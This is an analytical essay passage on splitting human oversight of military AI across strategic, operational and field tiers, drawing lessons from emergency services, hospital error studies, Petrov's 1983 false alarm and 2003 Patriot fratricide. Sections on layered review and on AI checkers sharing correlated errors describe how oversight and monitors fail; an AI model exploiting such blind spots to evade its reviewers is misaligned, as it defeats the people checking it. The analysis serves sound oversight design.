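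*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer framework from twenty researchers in fields from law to psychology. It separates three kinds of oversight and illustrates them with a hospital. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in the AI's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer notices that the AI's performance has drifted over many patients and retrains it. In compliance oversight, an officer responsible for the hospital's legal duties orders the retraining based on patients' reports.

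These kinds of oversight don't match the tiers exactly. A drone crew can do real-time oversight, but so can a headquarters officer who removes entries from a target list before it goes out. Systemic oversight needs records from many missions, which a crew lacks, so it fits a headquarters or the developer better. The framework's most useful requirement is that an organisation name the people who oversee, train them and give them the power to intervene. Otherwise, Gaube and colleagues warn, it may create an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They offer a template for recording these arrangements and fill it in for several fields, which shows that the categories are usable but not that they prevent any harm.

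The proposal closest to a military command system is SYNTHComm, short for Synthesized Command and Control. Annett and Giordano, who work at the U.S. National Defense University, published it in April 2026 as their own view. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, software sorts data, finds patterns and makes recommendations, and people check each output. At the middle levels, people can intervene at fixed points and must carry out certain reviews. At the highest level, systems adapt and act by themselves, and people rely on limits set and tests run before deployment. Commanders move a system between levels according to the mission and the risk. A person must approve actions above certain escalation thresholds, and logs record each decision for later audit.

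SYNTHComm calls for more human involvement when the risk is high and allows more autonomy when time is short, but the hardest cases are both risky and urgent. For example, a missile may be thirty seconds from a city while an airliner crosses the same radar screen. SYNTHComm doesn't specify which principle takes priority, who sets the thresholds, or which tier provides the people at the checkpoints, and these are the questions a plan for dividing oversight most needs to answer.

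Armies have used mission command in many wars, and Ekelhof describes how people actually work, but the grid, the hospital framework and SYNTHComm remain proposals. No trial has shown that adopting them reduces a unit's mistakes. Such a trial would not be hard to design. Two headquarters could work through the same exercise with the same planted errors, one using written duties for each tier and the other working as usual.

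### The general who can see the target

AI threatens this division by making it easier for senior officers to take over their subordinates' decisions. A headquarters that once waited hours for reports can now watch an engagement almost live, with software highlighting what matters, and senior officers then start to direct individual actions. Galey thinks they confuse "the ability to observe with the obligation to decide". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts the same effect when an AI picture seems to show everything, and cites the French army's observation that some centralising digital tools already slow down or discourage subordinates.

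Fear of blame is another reason commanders take decisions back from subordinates. American doctrine warns that they do this to protect themselves when superiors punish them for failures they could not reasonably have prevented. The audit logs needed for AI oversight could make this worse, because investigators could use them to trace each bad strike to the officer who delegated the decision.

Galey argues that everyone should share the same information, but that seeing it should not give headquarters the right to approve each action. His model is Britain's air defence in 1940. Radar stations and observers sent their reports through filter rooms, which gave commanders at every level a common picture of incoming raids. The local sector stations then launched the fighters and steered them towards the enemy without waiting for London. Galey answers the objection that this was a defensive battle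 by citing the Normandy invasion of 1944, when Allied headquarters planned the air campaign centrally but subordinate air commands redirected fighter-bombers as the Germans moved.

The examples show that organizations can share information while keeping decisions local. They are weaker evidence that senior officers will resist interfering, since no general in 1940 could watch through a pilot's gunsight. Interference is also sometimes right, and a general who knows that the building on the screen is a clinic should say so.

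A sensible rule could let senior officers halt any single strike but not overrule a crew that declines one. Stopping a strike adds a check, but ordering one may remove the crew's check, because the crew will hesitate to refuse a three-star general who has apparently seen the same video. The rule would lead to some missed threats, as at Bihac, and officers would need to record their vetoes so that someone could count them.

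### What a machine makes of a purpose

The other strain arises at the lower level, when the subordinate is a machine. Mission command works because a trained person understands what the superior would want in a situation the order didn't cover. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb had seven military helicopters on the American east coast, and for a week his orders amounted to "go help Americans". Nobody had to define "help" for his crews, who flew medical and rescue teams into the ruins in New York and at the Pentagon, often through dust that kept police and civilian helicopters away.

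Suppose a commander tells an autonomous drone to stop supplies from reaching the front. A human captain given that order would spare a convoy taking food to a besieged town, or at least ask first. The drone might do the same, or it might classify the food as supplies and stop the convoy. According to Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*, Brigadier General David Kumashiro of the U.S. Air Force suggested in 2019 that a program could embody part of a commander's intent, and that commanders could adjust its settings as they now instruct people. But an order's purpose matters most in situations nobody anticipated, and settings cannot account for those.

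Machines might be able to learn this. A modern language model may well infer that the food convoy is off limits. People also often misread orders, and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* calls misalignment first of all a problem between humans.

It is harder to know when to trust the machine. Commanders learn over months how a particular captain thinks, and the captain will think much the same way next week. A software update can change overnight how a whole fleet interprets orders, including orders it used to interpret correctly. A commander would need tests in which an order's wording conflicts with its purpose, repeated after every update. Where such tests are missing or the results are poor, the commander should give the machine narrow limits and leave judgments about the order's purpose to the people who supervise it.

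A more hopeful view is that AI could strengthen the lower ranks. In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper from NATO's centre for the study of command, Scherrenburg argues that software could give junior commanders and even individual soldiers analysis that used to require a headquarters, helping them make better decisions within their superior's intent. Software that runs on the drone or in the vehicle would also keep working after an enemy jammed its communications link.

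This is plausible, but Scherrenburg offers no measurements, and he raises several doubts himself. Soldiers who rely on such tools may lose skills, commanders may resist giving up power, and someone has to choose which data the software leaves out. Whoever makes that choice influences every platoon that uses the tool, even if each platoon formally decides for itself. Kumashiro wanted units to practise without the network regularly, not just once a year. Such practice would at least show whether soldiers could still make decisions when the advice stopped.

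Both predictions could come true in the same army. Software that sends analysis down to a platoon makes local decisions easier, and software that sends the platoon's video up to a general makes it easier for the general to interfere. An army that buys both still has to decide who may give orders based on what they see.

### "Someone else has checked it"

Dividing oversight can make each person less careful because they rely on someone else's check. An analyst may approve a target without examining it closely because the pilot will review it, and the pilot may then release the bomb on the assumption that the analyst was thorough. A Just Security article on control from design to operation warns against assuming that human control exists when in practice it may not.

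Suppose a list has 100 bad entries, and one careful reviewer would catch 80 of them. Three equally careful reviewers, working independently, would together catch about 99. But if each of them relaxes because of the other two and catches only 40 percent, together they would catch about 78, slightly fewer than one reviewer who believed that nobody else would check. Even the figure of 99 is optimistic, because all three could miss errors with a shared cause, such as an outdated database that they all consult.

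The remedy is to give each reviewer a different question and make the answer visible. An entry might reach the crew with a note saying "building's use confirmed on Monday from a new image; people nearby not checked", so the crew knows what is left to check. The drawback is that nobody repeats the analyst's work, so a mistake in it may go unnoticed. For the most dangerous errors, an organisation should have a second person check the same question without seeing the first answer.

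### Whether layers are too slow

Most divided oversight takes place before anyone sees a launcher. Leaders can spend weeks on the rules, and a headquarters can spend the previous day on the search area and the data. Only the crew's check has to fit into the last minute, when three approvals in a row would be far too slow for a moving launcher. Galey adds that simple plans help, because headquarters is tempted to insist on approving every change when a plan depends on exact timing.

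Armies already accept that some situations can't wait for the full targeting process. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) covers targeting from political guidance to the commands that carry out the strikes, but its procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence.

The objection still holds for reserved decisions about targets that appear without warning, because no arrangement can ensure that a hard question is decided both quickly and by someone senior. An army can, however, keep a deputy on duty at all hours, set a deadline for an answer, and decide beforehand what happens if none arrives. A planned strike near a hospital should then not go ahead. If troops are under fire, the commander on the scene could be allowed to act within stated limits, which is the rule that the pilots over Bihac needed.

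### One drone unit

A hypothetical unit has twelve drones that search a border region for mobile missile launchers. Software on each drone picks out possible launchers, and a crew on the ground must approve every strike. The numbers below are examples, and a real army would have to set its own.

| Tier | Decides | Monitors | May stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic: ministry and senior command | Whether units may use the software; that it may propose launchers but never people; how many missed threats one wrong strike is worth; which strikes crews may not approve alone | Both kinds of error across all units, every month; test results after each software update | The software, in every unit |
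| Operational: headquarters | Where and when the drones search; which databases they use; strikes with more than two expected civilian deaths or within 500 metres of a hospital | Crews' refusals and their reasons; the age of the data; total expected deaths; a sample of footage in which the software found nothing | A mission, a database, or all of the unit's flights |
| Field: drone crew | Whether to strike this launcher now, if the decision is not reserved | People and vehicles near the target; whether the drone stays in its area; the radio link | A single strike, or any drone that the crew controls |

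The decision on a reserved strike goes to a duty officer at headquarters, who has ten minutes to answer. If the officer does not answer in time, the crew does not strike. If the radio link fails, a drone may go on searching but may not fire. Generals may watch any video and stop any strike, but if they disagree with a crew's refusal, they can only send the crew new information and ask it to look again.

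Suppose the software marks an object as a launcher, but the crew sees a fire engine with its ladder raised. The crew refuses the target and writes down why. An officer at headquarters notices that this is the third such refusal in nine days, and that all three came after a software update. The officer stops the unit's drones from proposing targets and reports to senior command, which finds the same pattern in two other units and withdraws the update everywhere. The crews can go back to the previous version if it passes its tests. Otherwise, they will have to search the video by eye and will overlook some launchers. The ministry should have decided before the first flight how long it could accept that.

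## How emergency services divide decisions and where AI enters

The drone unit is hypothetical, but American fire services have worked under a comparable division of duties since the 1970s. California's agencies developed the Incident Command System after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from different departments at the same fires had incompatible radios and different words for the same equipment. The system now also covers floods, searches, chemical spills and disease outbreaks. It is part of a national framework that many agencies must use. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* reminds staff that a statute and a presidential directive require it.

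### One commander, five subordinates

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) course *NIMS Overview for Senior Officials* gives the incident commander overall responsibility for the response, including setting its objectives. A planning section turns the objectives into an incident action plan, which lists what crews will do during a fixed time called an operational period. An operations section directs the crews, logistics finds the equipment, and finance tracks the cost. The commander fills only the positions that the incident requires, so at a kitchen fire one captain does all of this and gives the plan out loud. An incident with hazardous materials always needs a written plan.

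Each responder has one supervisor, so a crew from the next county cannot receive contradictory orders from two chiefs. If several agencies share responsibility for an incident, their leaders can form a unified command. They then agree on one set of objectives and one plan, and each responder still has one supervisor.

A supervisor should have about five subordinates. At that ratio, 25 crews need six supervisors and 125 crews need 31, counting those who supervise other supervisors. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* treats the number as a guideline that varies with the task, the hazards and the distances involved. A supervisor with too many subordinates should appoint others to supervise some of them. The ratio is a poor guide to how many drones one person can watch, because it comes from supervising people, who can solve many problems alone. The underlying principle, that the number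 of supervisors should grow with the work, is more useful. A headquarters ignores this principle if it buys software to produce ten times as many targets but keeps the same three reviewers.

The system also has a safety officer, who advises the commander on risks to responders. According to FEMA's *Safety Officer* (2021), this person has emergency authority to stop unsafe actions at any time. If a roof starts to sag above a crew, the safety officer can order the crew out and explain to the commander afterwards, but the commander remains in charge of the overall response.

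The safety officer is a good model for AI oversight because the officer can stop an operation without having to run it. Likewise, an officer who halts a faulty targeting tool should not have to take over the campaign or first persuade the person who wants the targets. FEMA also expects the safety officer to know the work. Even the lowest of the position's three grades requires eight courses and experience in a more junior safety position, and the officer must do the job in an incident or an exercise at least once every two years.

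A safety officer can see a sagging roof, but a bad map inside a computer may look exactly like a good one. FEMA lets safety officers call in specialists for hazards they don't understand, such as chemicals. A safety officer responsible for AI would need similar help.

### What leaves the scene

The incident commander decides how to fight the fire, within any limits set by elected officials and agency heads. These officials usually hold the legal powers, such as declaring an emergency or ordering an evacuation, and they settle disputes when commanders at two fires need the same helicopters. They also delegate authority to the commander, sometimes in a document written before any fire starts. The document can set spending limits, legal restrictions, reporting duties and a plan for evaluating the ongoing response.

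The emergency operations centre sits between the two. It is a room or online meeting where staff collect and check information and find resources. It usually supports the commander and does not give orders, although some centres also provide policy direction. In Britain's gold, silver and bronze structure, by contrast, the silver commander is part of the chain of command. A silver commander who relies on a bad computer forecast can give a bad order, whereas staff in an American operations centre are more likely to give bad advice or send the wrong number of engines.

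Evacuations are difficult under either arrangement. The crews at the fire can see where it is heading, but an official elsewhere may have to approve the order, and the warning software is often in a third location. Officials and crews may have only a few minutes to coordinate.

### A bureaucracy that changes shape

In a 2001 study, the organisational scholars Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts examined how such a bureaucratic system could cope with fires that change by the minute. They interviewed members of one large fire department, watched them work and read the department's documents, then built an explanation from what they found rather than starting with a theory to test.

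*Integrated System Design* (Naikar and Elix, 2016) describes how fire crews organise themselves during an incident. The first captain to arrive takes command, makes a plan and assigns roles to the crews that follow. As the fire changes, the commander opens and closes positions, and moves people between them or sends them home. Formal rank stays fixed, but informal authority to decide moves to whoever has the most relevant expertise, so a chief may defer to a junior firefighter who understands the chemicals in a burning warehouse. If the plan fails, the commander pulls the crews back, reorganises them and tries something else.

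Firefighters can break rules, too. The department's procedures forbade teams from attacking a fire from opposite sides, because one team can drive the flames into the other. But one firefighter described a fire where this was the main tactic. The department accepted such improvisation if it served the organisation's goals and was unlikely to hurt anyone.

A fixed table of who oversees what, like the one for the drone unit, would need some of this flexibility. When a fire-spread model starts to go wrong, the best person to judge it may be a young analyst who knows how it handles wind. The analyst's warning has to reach the commander without passing through four layers of people who know less. The equivalent of pulling back is to switch the model off and return to paper maps, which works only if people still know how to use them.

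Bigley and Roberts did not compare the department they studied with others that lacked these habits, so their study explains how flexibility can work inside a hierarchy but does not show how many lives it saves. The system also does not always work on a larger scale. Moynihan's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* notes that success with forest fires led the federal government to make the system its preferred approach to emergencies, and that it then seemingly failed in the response to the hurricane. None of the later reviews questioned the basic idea, but Groenendaal et al. point out that scholars still disagree about it. Some want a temporary central chain of command for large emergencies, while others would leave more decisions to separate organisations that coordinate with each other.

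### Who confirms the smoke

Wildfire cameras are the clearest case of AI at the bottom of this structure. California's state fire agency, Cal Fire, and the University of California San Diego use software to look for smoke in pictures from more than 1,000 cameras. When the software flags something, staff at a command centre look at the picture before they send crews. At about three one morning in July 2023, the software flagged a fire in a remote part of the Cleveland National Forest, east of San Diego. A fire captain confirmed it and sent about 60 firefighters, who put it out within 45 minutes, before anyone had called the emergency number.

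Unlike the officer who opens the same database entry as the software, the person who confirms can add information, because many of the cameras turn and zoom, and a second camera may cover the same hillside. That information is often needed because fog, dust and steam can all look like smoke.

The harm from each kind of error is also different here than in a strike. A wasted trip takes a crew an hour or so, while a missed fire can destroy a town. If a missed fire is 50 times as bad as a wasted trip, then by the formula for the white van, an engine should go whenever the chance of a real fire is above about 2 percent. Someone should still confirm alerts first because there can be so many of them. If each of 1,000 cameras raised one false alarm every ten days, crews would make 100 wasted trips a day and might be away when a real fire started. A person who needs a minute for each alert could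 check all 100 in under two hours.

That person's occasional mistakes are tolerable because somebody will usually see the smoke and phone. A mistaken rejection delays the response, which may be serious on a windy day, but it rarely leaves a fire undiscovered.

The person who confirms a fire doesn't always work for the fire service. Pano AI, an American company that sells camera-based fire detection, has its own analysts review possible fires before it alerts customers. A small fire department therefore doesn't have to staff a night desk, but it also never sees the alerts the analysts rejected, so it should ask for a sample of them.

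Emergency calls provide better evidence on confirmation. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, Stig Blomberg and colleagues tested software that listened to calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The software alone recognised 85 percent of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5 percent for dispatchers without its help. It also raised more false alarms, with about 18 percent of its alerts correct, compared with 56 percent of the dispatchers' own suspicions.

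The trial then compared how dispatchers handled calls that the software had flagged. Those who saw the alert recognised 93.1 percent of the cardiac arrests, compared with 90.5 percent for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The software's better detection made little difference once a person had to act on it, possibly because dispatchers had learned that most alerts were false. The software has probably improved since, but a fire service that buys a camera system should still measure how quickly crews leave for real fires, as well as how many fires the software spots.

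Higher up, planning staff use forecasts of where a fire will spread. Cal Fire uses simulations from the company Technosylva, which combine a fire's position with data on weather, terrain and vegetation. Unlike most target analysts, a planner can check a forecast by waiting an hour and comparing it with the fire. If the fire has crossed a road where the model predicted it would stop, the planner has reason to distrust the next forecast too.

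Written plans are harder to check this way. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Homeland Security tested generative AI that helped local governments draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a town will reduce damage from future disasters. The town has months to find mistakes in such a plan. But an incident action plan assigns crews their work for the next shift, so if software drafts one, someone who has seen the site should read it before the briefing.

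The public also uses AI directly. In May 2025 California launched a Cal Fire chatbot that answers questions about wildfires in 70 languages. When the news site CalMatters tried it, the chatbot could not tell people about evacuation orders and gave wrong information about how much of a fire crews had contained. No officer approves each answer before a resident reads it, so the agency has to check the chatbot by testing it beforehand and reading samples of its answers.

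For warnings that go out to everyone at once, two failures are more instructive than any AI trial so far. Neither needed AI.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

At 8:07 on a Saturday morning, Hawaii's emergency management agency falsely warned the whole state, about 1.4 million people, that a ballistic missile was on its way. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reconstructs the events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert systems.

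The midnight supervisor decided to run a surprise drill during the shift change. The day supervisor thought it was only for the outgoing shift, so was not there to supervise. The midnight supervisor then phoned the warning officers, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill", a sentence that belonged in the script for a real attack.

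Three officers heard the recording on a speakerphone. One later wrote of hearing only "this is not a drill" and believing the threat was real. The FCC could not judge how credible this account was, because the officer refused an interview. The officer chose the live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together, then clicked yes at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

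The confirmation box could not catch this mistake, because someone who believes a missile is coming will confirm the alert. Asking the same person twice only catches accidental clicks. The box also used the same words for tests and real alerts and did not show the text of the message again.

The other officers had understood that it was an exercise, so a colleague could have caught the mistake. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators that a second sign-off would have prevented the alert, but the agency had no rule requiring one. The wrong click happened at the field tier, where an officer carried out a single action. The supervisors who ran the drill and the leaders who wrote the rules had left that officer as the only safeguard.

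Neither broadcasters nor phone companies had any discretion to question the alert, and most broadcasters passed it on within seconds. A few did not relay it because they had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. This accidental gap was the only thing that limited the false alert's spread. McGinnis reported that the gap was being fixed, which is sensible for a real missile but also removes that limit on false alerts.

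The agency noticed its mistake within a minute, when the officer's own phone sounded the alarm. Its director told the governor at 8:09 and Pacific Command, which already knew there was no missile, at 8:10. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmissions but did not recall the messages already on people's phones or tell anyone they were safe.

For the next quarter of an hour, staff phoned counties and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their own lines. They posted a correction on social media at 8:20. The governor, who had forgotten his Twitter password, shared it four minutes later. At 8:27 staff met to discuss how to send a correction through the alert systems, and at 8:30 they called FEMA to ask which type of message to use. The people on the call agreed in 45 seconds. The correction reached phones and televisions at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert,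 while a missile from North Korea would have taken about 20 minutes to arrive.

Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that the false alarm had also damaged the credibility of future warnings. The agency had caught the error easily but had no correction ready to send, because it had never planned for a false alert. Afterwards it wrote a correction template and required two officers to approve every alert and test. The FCC's staff planned to recommend that a second person approve any high-impact alert that would reach a large share of the population. An army could apply the same principle by setting the number of approvals according to how widely a mistake would spread. One crew's decision to strike might need no further approval, while a change to the software on every drone would need several.

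### Los Angeles, 9 January 2025

Two days into the worst fires in Los Angeles history, county officials prepared an evacuation warning for people near the Kenneth Fire, a new fire in the western San Fernando Valley. They prepared it correctly, according to Insurance Journal (2025), but it went to the entire county. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025) estimated that nearly 10 million people received it.

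Officials had used software from a company called Genasys to draw a shape on a map around the area at risk. Somewhere between their screen and the federal system that passes alerts to phones, the shape disappeared. The software then fell back on the whole county, as Genasys's chief executive explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* (2025). He said the company had never managed to reproduce the error and did not know whether its software was to blame. Yet the company had told its customers that the fault lay in the newer version of the software, according to Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?*

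The error arose at the operational tier, in a tool that county staff used to coordinate warnings, but no one there had made a bad decision. Hawaii's remedy of having a second officer review the draft would have failed, because the officer would have seen the right message and the right target area and approved it. The check had to come after the software handed over the alert and before it reached any phones. It could be as simple as a line on the sender's screen showing that the message would now reach 10 million people.

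In its reply to Congress, Los Angeles County said it cancelled the message at once and issued a clarification. The Long Beach Post reports that the correction went out within 20 minutes, about half the time Hawaii took. But the county didn't understand the fault and so couldn't fix it, and another wrong message went out the next day. Good Morning America reports that county officials sent each other photographs of the mistaken alerts to work out what was happening. Three days into the emergency, they wrote to a general FCC mailbox about an "unknown system error". Garcia's report found that Genasys had failed to tell the county that the shape was missing. The company has since added safeguards.

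Someone had also decided, perhaps without much thought, what the software should do when it had no shape. It could send the alert to everybody and risk a wrong action on a huge scale, or send it to nobody and risk a missed threat. If a fire is near one suburb, it is better to hold the message for a few seconds and ask the sender. For a tsunami, warning the whole coast might be right. The county's leaders should choose the default, rather than leave a programmer to guess, because they answer for both kinds of error.

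Los Angeles also missed a threat on the night the fires started, when residents of west Altadena received no evacuation warning for hours. All 17 people then known to have died in the Eaton fire died there. Firehouse found that a single person from the county's emergency office was sending alerts for three fires in a county of 10 million people. The records identify who sent the alerts, but others may have been deciding where the warnings should go, so the records do not prove that overwork caused the delay. Even so, requiring a second person to approve every alert, without adding staff, could have made the delay in Altadena longer.

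### An enemy changes the problem

Armies could copy several of these arrangements almost directly. They could give one person the power to stop a system but not to run it, require a second approval for actions with a wide reach, and display what the software is about to do alongside what the officer asked for. Prepared corrections would help armies less. Officials in Hawaii could tell people that no missile was coming, but headquarters cannot correct a strike after the bomb has landed, so armies have to do more of their checking before they act.

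Emergency services also get help from nearly everyone they deal with in catching and correcting mistakes. Pacific Command knew there was no missile, broadcasters spread the correction, and residents of Los Angeles could look out of the window for smoke. In a war, the people who know that a building is a clinic may live on the other side of the front, unable to call the headquarters that has listed it as a depot. If they do get through, an officer has to consider whether they are lying.

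Unlike a fire, an enemy can learn a system's weaknesses and exploit them. If a military sensor had trouble with fog, as a smoke detector might, an enemy who knew this would wait for fog to attack. An enemy can also exploit rules for stopping. A fire service can tell its safety officers to halt work whenever they are in doubt, since the worst result is usually a delay. But if an army grounded its drones after any three strange readings, its enemy would soon learn how to produce them. The army would need another way to search for launchers while the drones were grounded.

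## Which tier catches which errors

An army can catch mistakes before a strike by having several people approve each action in turn. If an analyst, a headquarters officer and a pilot work independently and each catch 80 percent of the bad targets that reach them, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or eight in every 1,000.

The same reviewers can also reject good targets. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good targets they see, only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, will pass all three reviews. Some of the 14 percent rejected will be launchers that later fire. A fourth reviewer would stop about six of the eight remaining bad targets but would raise the share of good targets rejected to nearly 19 percent.

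### When reviewers disagree

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways for an organisation to choose projects. In what it calls a hierarchy, two reviewers must both approve a project, while in a "polyarchy" either reviewer can approve it alone. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) describes the second review as a second hurdle in a hierarchy and a second chance in a polyarchy. If each reviewer independently approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p), which is always at least as high. The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

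The two arrangements treat a proposal differently only when the reviewers disagree, so the better one depends on how many of the disputed proposals are good and how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are bad. If two of the reviewers above check every target, they will disagree about 90 of the good ones and 16 of the bad ones. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed threat, bombing all the disputed targets does 144 units of harm and sparing them does 90, so either reviewer should have a veto. If the two errors are equally bad, the army should bomb the disputed targets. A fire service should send an engine if either of two people sees smoke, because a missed fire is far worse than a wasted trip.

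Sah and Stiglitz also found that reviewers in a hierarchy should each be less strict than reviewers in a polyarchy, because another check comes before or after their own. This is sensible in their model, where both reviewers' strictness is matched to the quality of both. It is dangerous when a reviewer misjudges the other check, as when an analyst relies on a pilot who then arrives above thick cloud and can't see the ground.

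### Errors that all the reviewers share

The 0.8 percent figure depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), by the same two economists, notes that under this assumption only cost would prevent an organisation from deciding perfectly by arranging enough reviewers in the right way, provided they did better than chance.

Now suppose that 15 percent of the bad targets look good because of outdated entries in a database that all three reviewers use, and that none of them can see past it. All of those targets get through, along with 0.8 percent of the others:

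0.15 + 0.85 × 0.008 = 0.157

So 157 of the 1,000 bad targets get through instead of eight. A fourth reviewer with the same database would reduce this to 151, and adding more could not bring it below 150.

Replacing the third reviewer with someone who has a separate source, such as a contact who lives near the building, catches many more bad targets. The first two reviewers let through 18.4 percent of the bad targets. If the third catches 80 percent of these, including the outdated ones, only 3.7 percent get through. Even a mediocre third reviewer who catches half of them leaves 9.2 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for a good reviewer using the old database. Another tier therefore helps with these errors only if the people there know something the others don't, so after a strike like the one on the school in Minab, where the reviewers got their information matters more than how many of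 them checked the target.

An army could easily add an AI checker at every tier, but the checkers may make many of the same errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. Asking the same model again was almost useless because it nearly always repeated its errors. Even for open models from different families, the correlation between the underlying judgements averaged about 0.6, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

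Their formula gives the error rate of a majority vote among an unlimited number of equally accurate models as Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 0.8 and ρ at 0.6, the vote is wrong about 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single model. Even an unlimited number of reviewers would therefore remove less than a third of the errors.

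Buying the second checker from another company may not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. When they read judgements from the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9 percent against 9.8 percent, and it was slightly higher when they read the same activity another way.

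They also describe a test that needs no answer key. A headquarters could ask two models whether a building is in military use and, separately, whether it is not. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The test finds only contradictions, so two models that consistently mistake the clinic for a depot will pass.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. People make different mistakes, which is a good reason to keep them in a chain of checks even where software is more accurate. That advantage disappears if they form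 their opinions by reading the software's output.

### What hospitals catch, and when

Hospitals have measured how often later stages catch earlier mistakes. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) traced 334 medication errors that had harmed a patient or could have, in 11 units of two Boston hospitals over six months. The process had four stages: a doctor ordered the drug, someone copied the order, the pharmacy dispensed the drug and a nurse gave it to the patient.

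| Stage at which the error occurred | Errors | Caught before reaching the patient | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's order | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Copying the order | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Giving the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |

Nurses made 86 percent of all the catches, including 55 of the 63 doctors' errors, but almost nobody caught the nurses' own mistakes, because no one came after them. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), a companion article from the same project, reports that none of the errors made at the last stage were caught.

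The true figure is probably somewhat higher. The investigators relied partly on reports from staff, and a nurse who reports catching a doctor's error may not report noticing that she had picked up the wrong syringe herself. The rates also vary between hospitals. *Medication error and associated factors among adults admitted to emergency ward*, a 2022 study at an Ethiopian hospital, found that nearly 98 percent of 491 errors reached the patient. People at later stages may lack the time or information to catch errors.

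A pilot is in much the same position as the nurse. The pilot can refuse to bomb the clinic, but if he or she chooses the wrong building, nobody further down the chain can correct the mistake. An autonomous drone has the same problem at the moment of attack. The army has to prevent errors at this stage through training, testing and limits on the weapon, or add a second check before release.

One of the Boston hospitals had a problem similar to the outdated database. Pharmacists there were supposed to check every order against the patient's allergies, but they knew only about allergies that someone had noted in the orders. As many as six people could record an allergy in different parts of the file, and doctors had no single place to look it up. About a third of the orders for drugs to which patients were allergic got past the remaining checks. A second pharmacist with the same information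 would not have helped, but someone who asked the patient about allergies might have.

Nurses could catch a bad order but could not fix its causes. Leape and colleagues attributed 78 percent of the errors to seven faulty systems, such as those for sharing drug information and checking doses. Most of the faults were design flaws that people higher in the organisation had introduced years earlier, and ward staff often could not recognise them.

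### The watch officer and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, had to evaluate the warning and pass it up the chain of command. He reported a false alarm. By his later account, he reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted a new system that had entered service too quickly. Ground radars detected nothing in the minutes that followed. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

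Petrov had no better view of the American missile fields than the satellites did, but he knew how a real attack would probably look and how unreliable the system was. Generals higher up might have thought of the same things, but they would have had less time and only a short report to go on.

Petrov's case is weak evidence for a general rule. The details come largely from his own interviews, and he said he had been far from certain. If the United States had fired five missiles to destroy the Soviet command before a larger attack, his reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real warning. His superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation, so a different report from him would not necessarily have started a war.

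An American false alarm in 1979 needed a different kind of check. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, mentions that data from a training tape entered the American warning computers, which then reported a major Soviet attack. Petrov's reasoning would have failed here, because he expected a real attack to be massive and the tape simulated a massive one. American officers instead checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

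### The Patriots of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence units attacked their own side. On March 23, one shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile. About a week later, another Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

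The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries at the time fired automatically unless someone overrode them. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, a human in the loop confirmed the attack on an aircraft that the system had misidentified.

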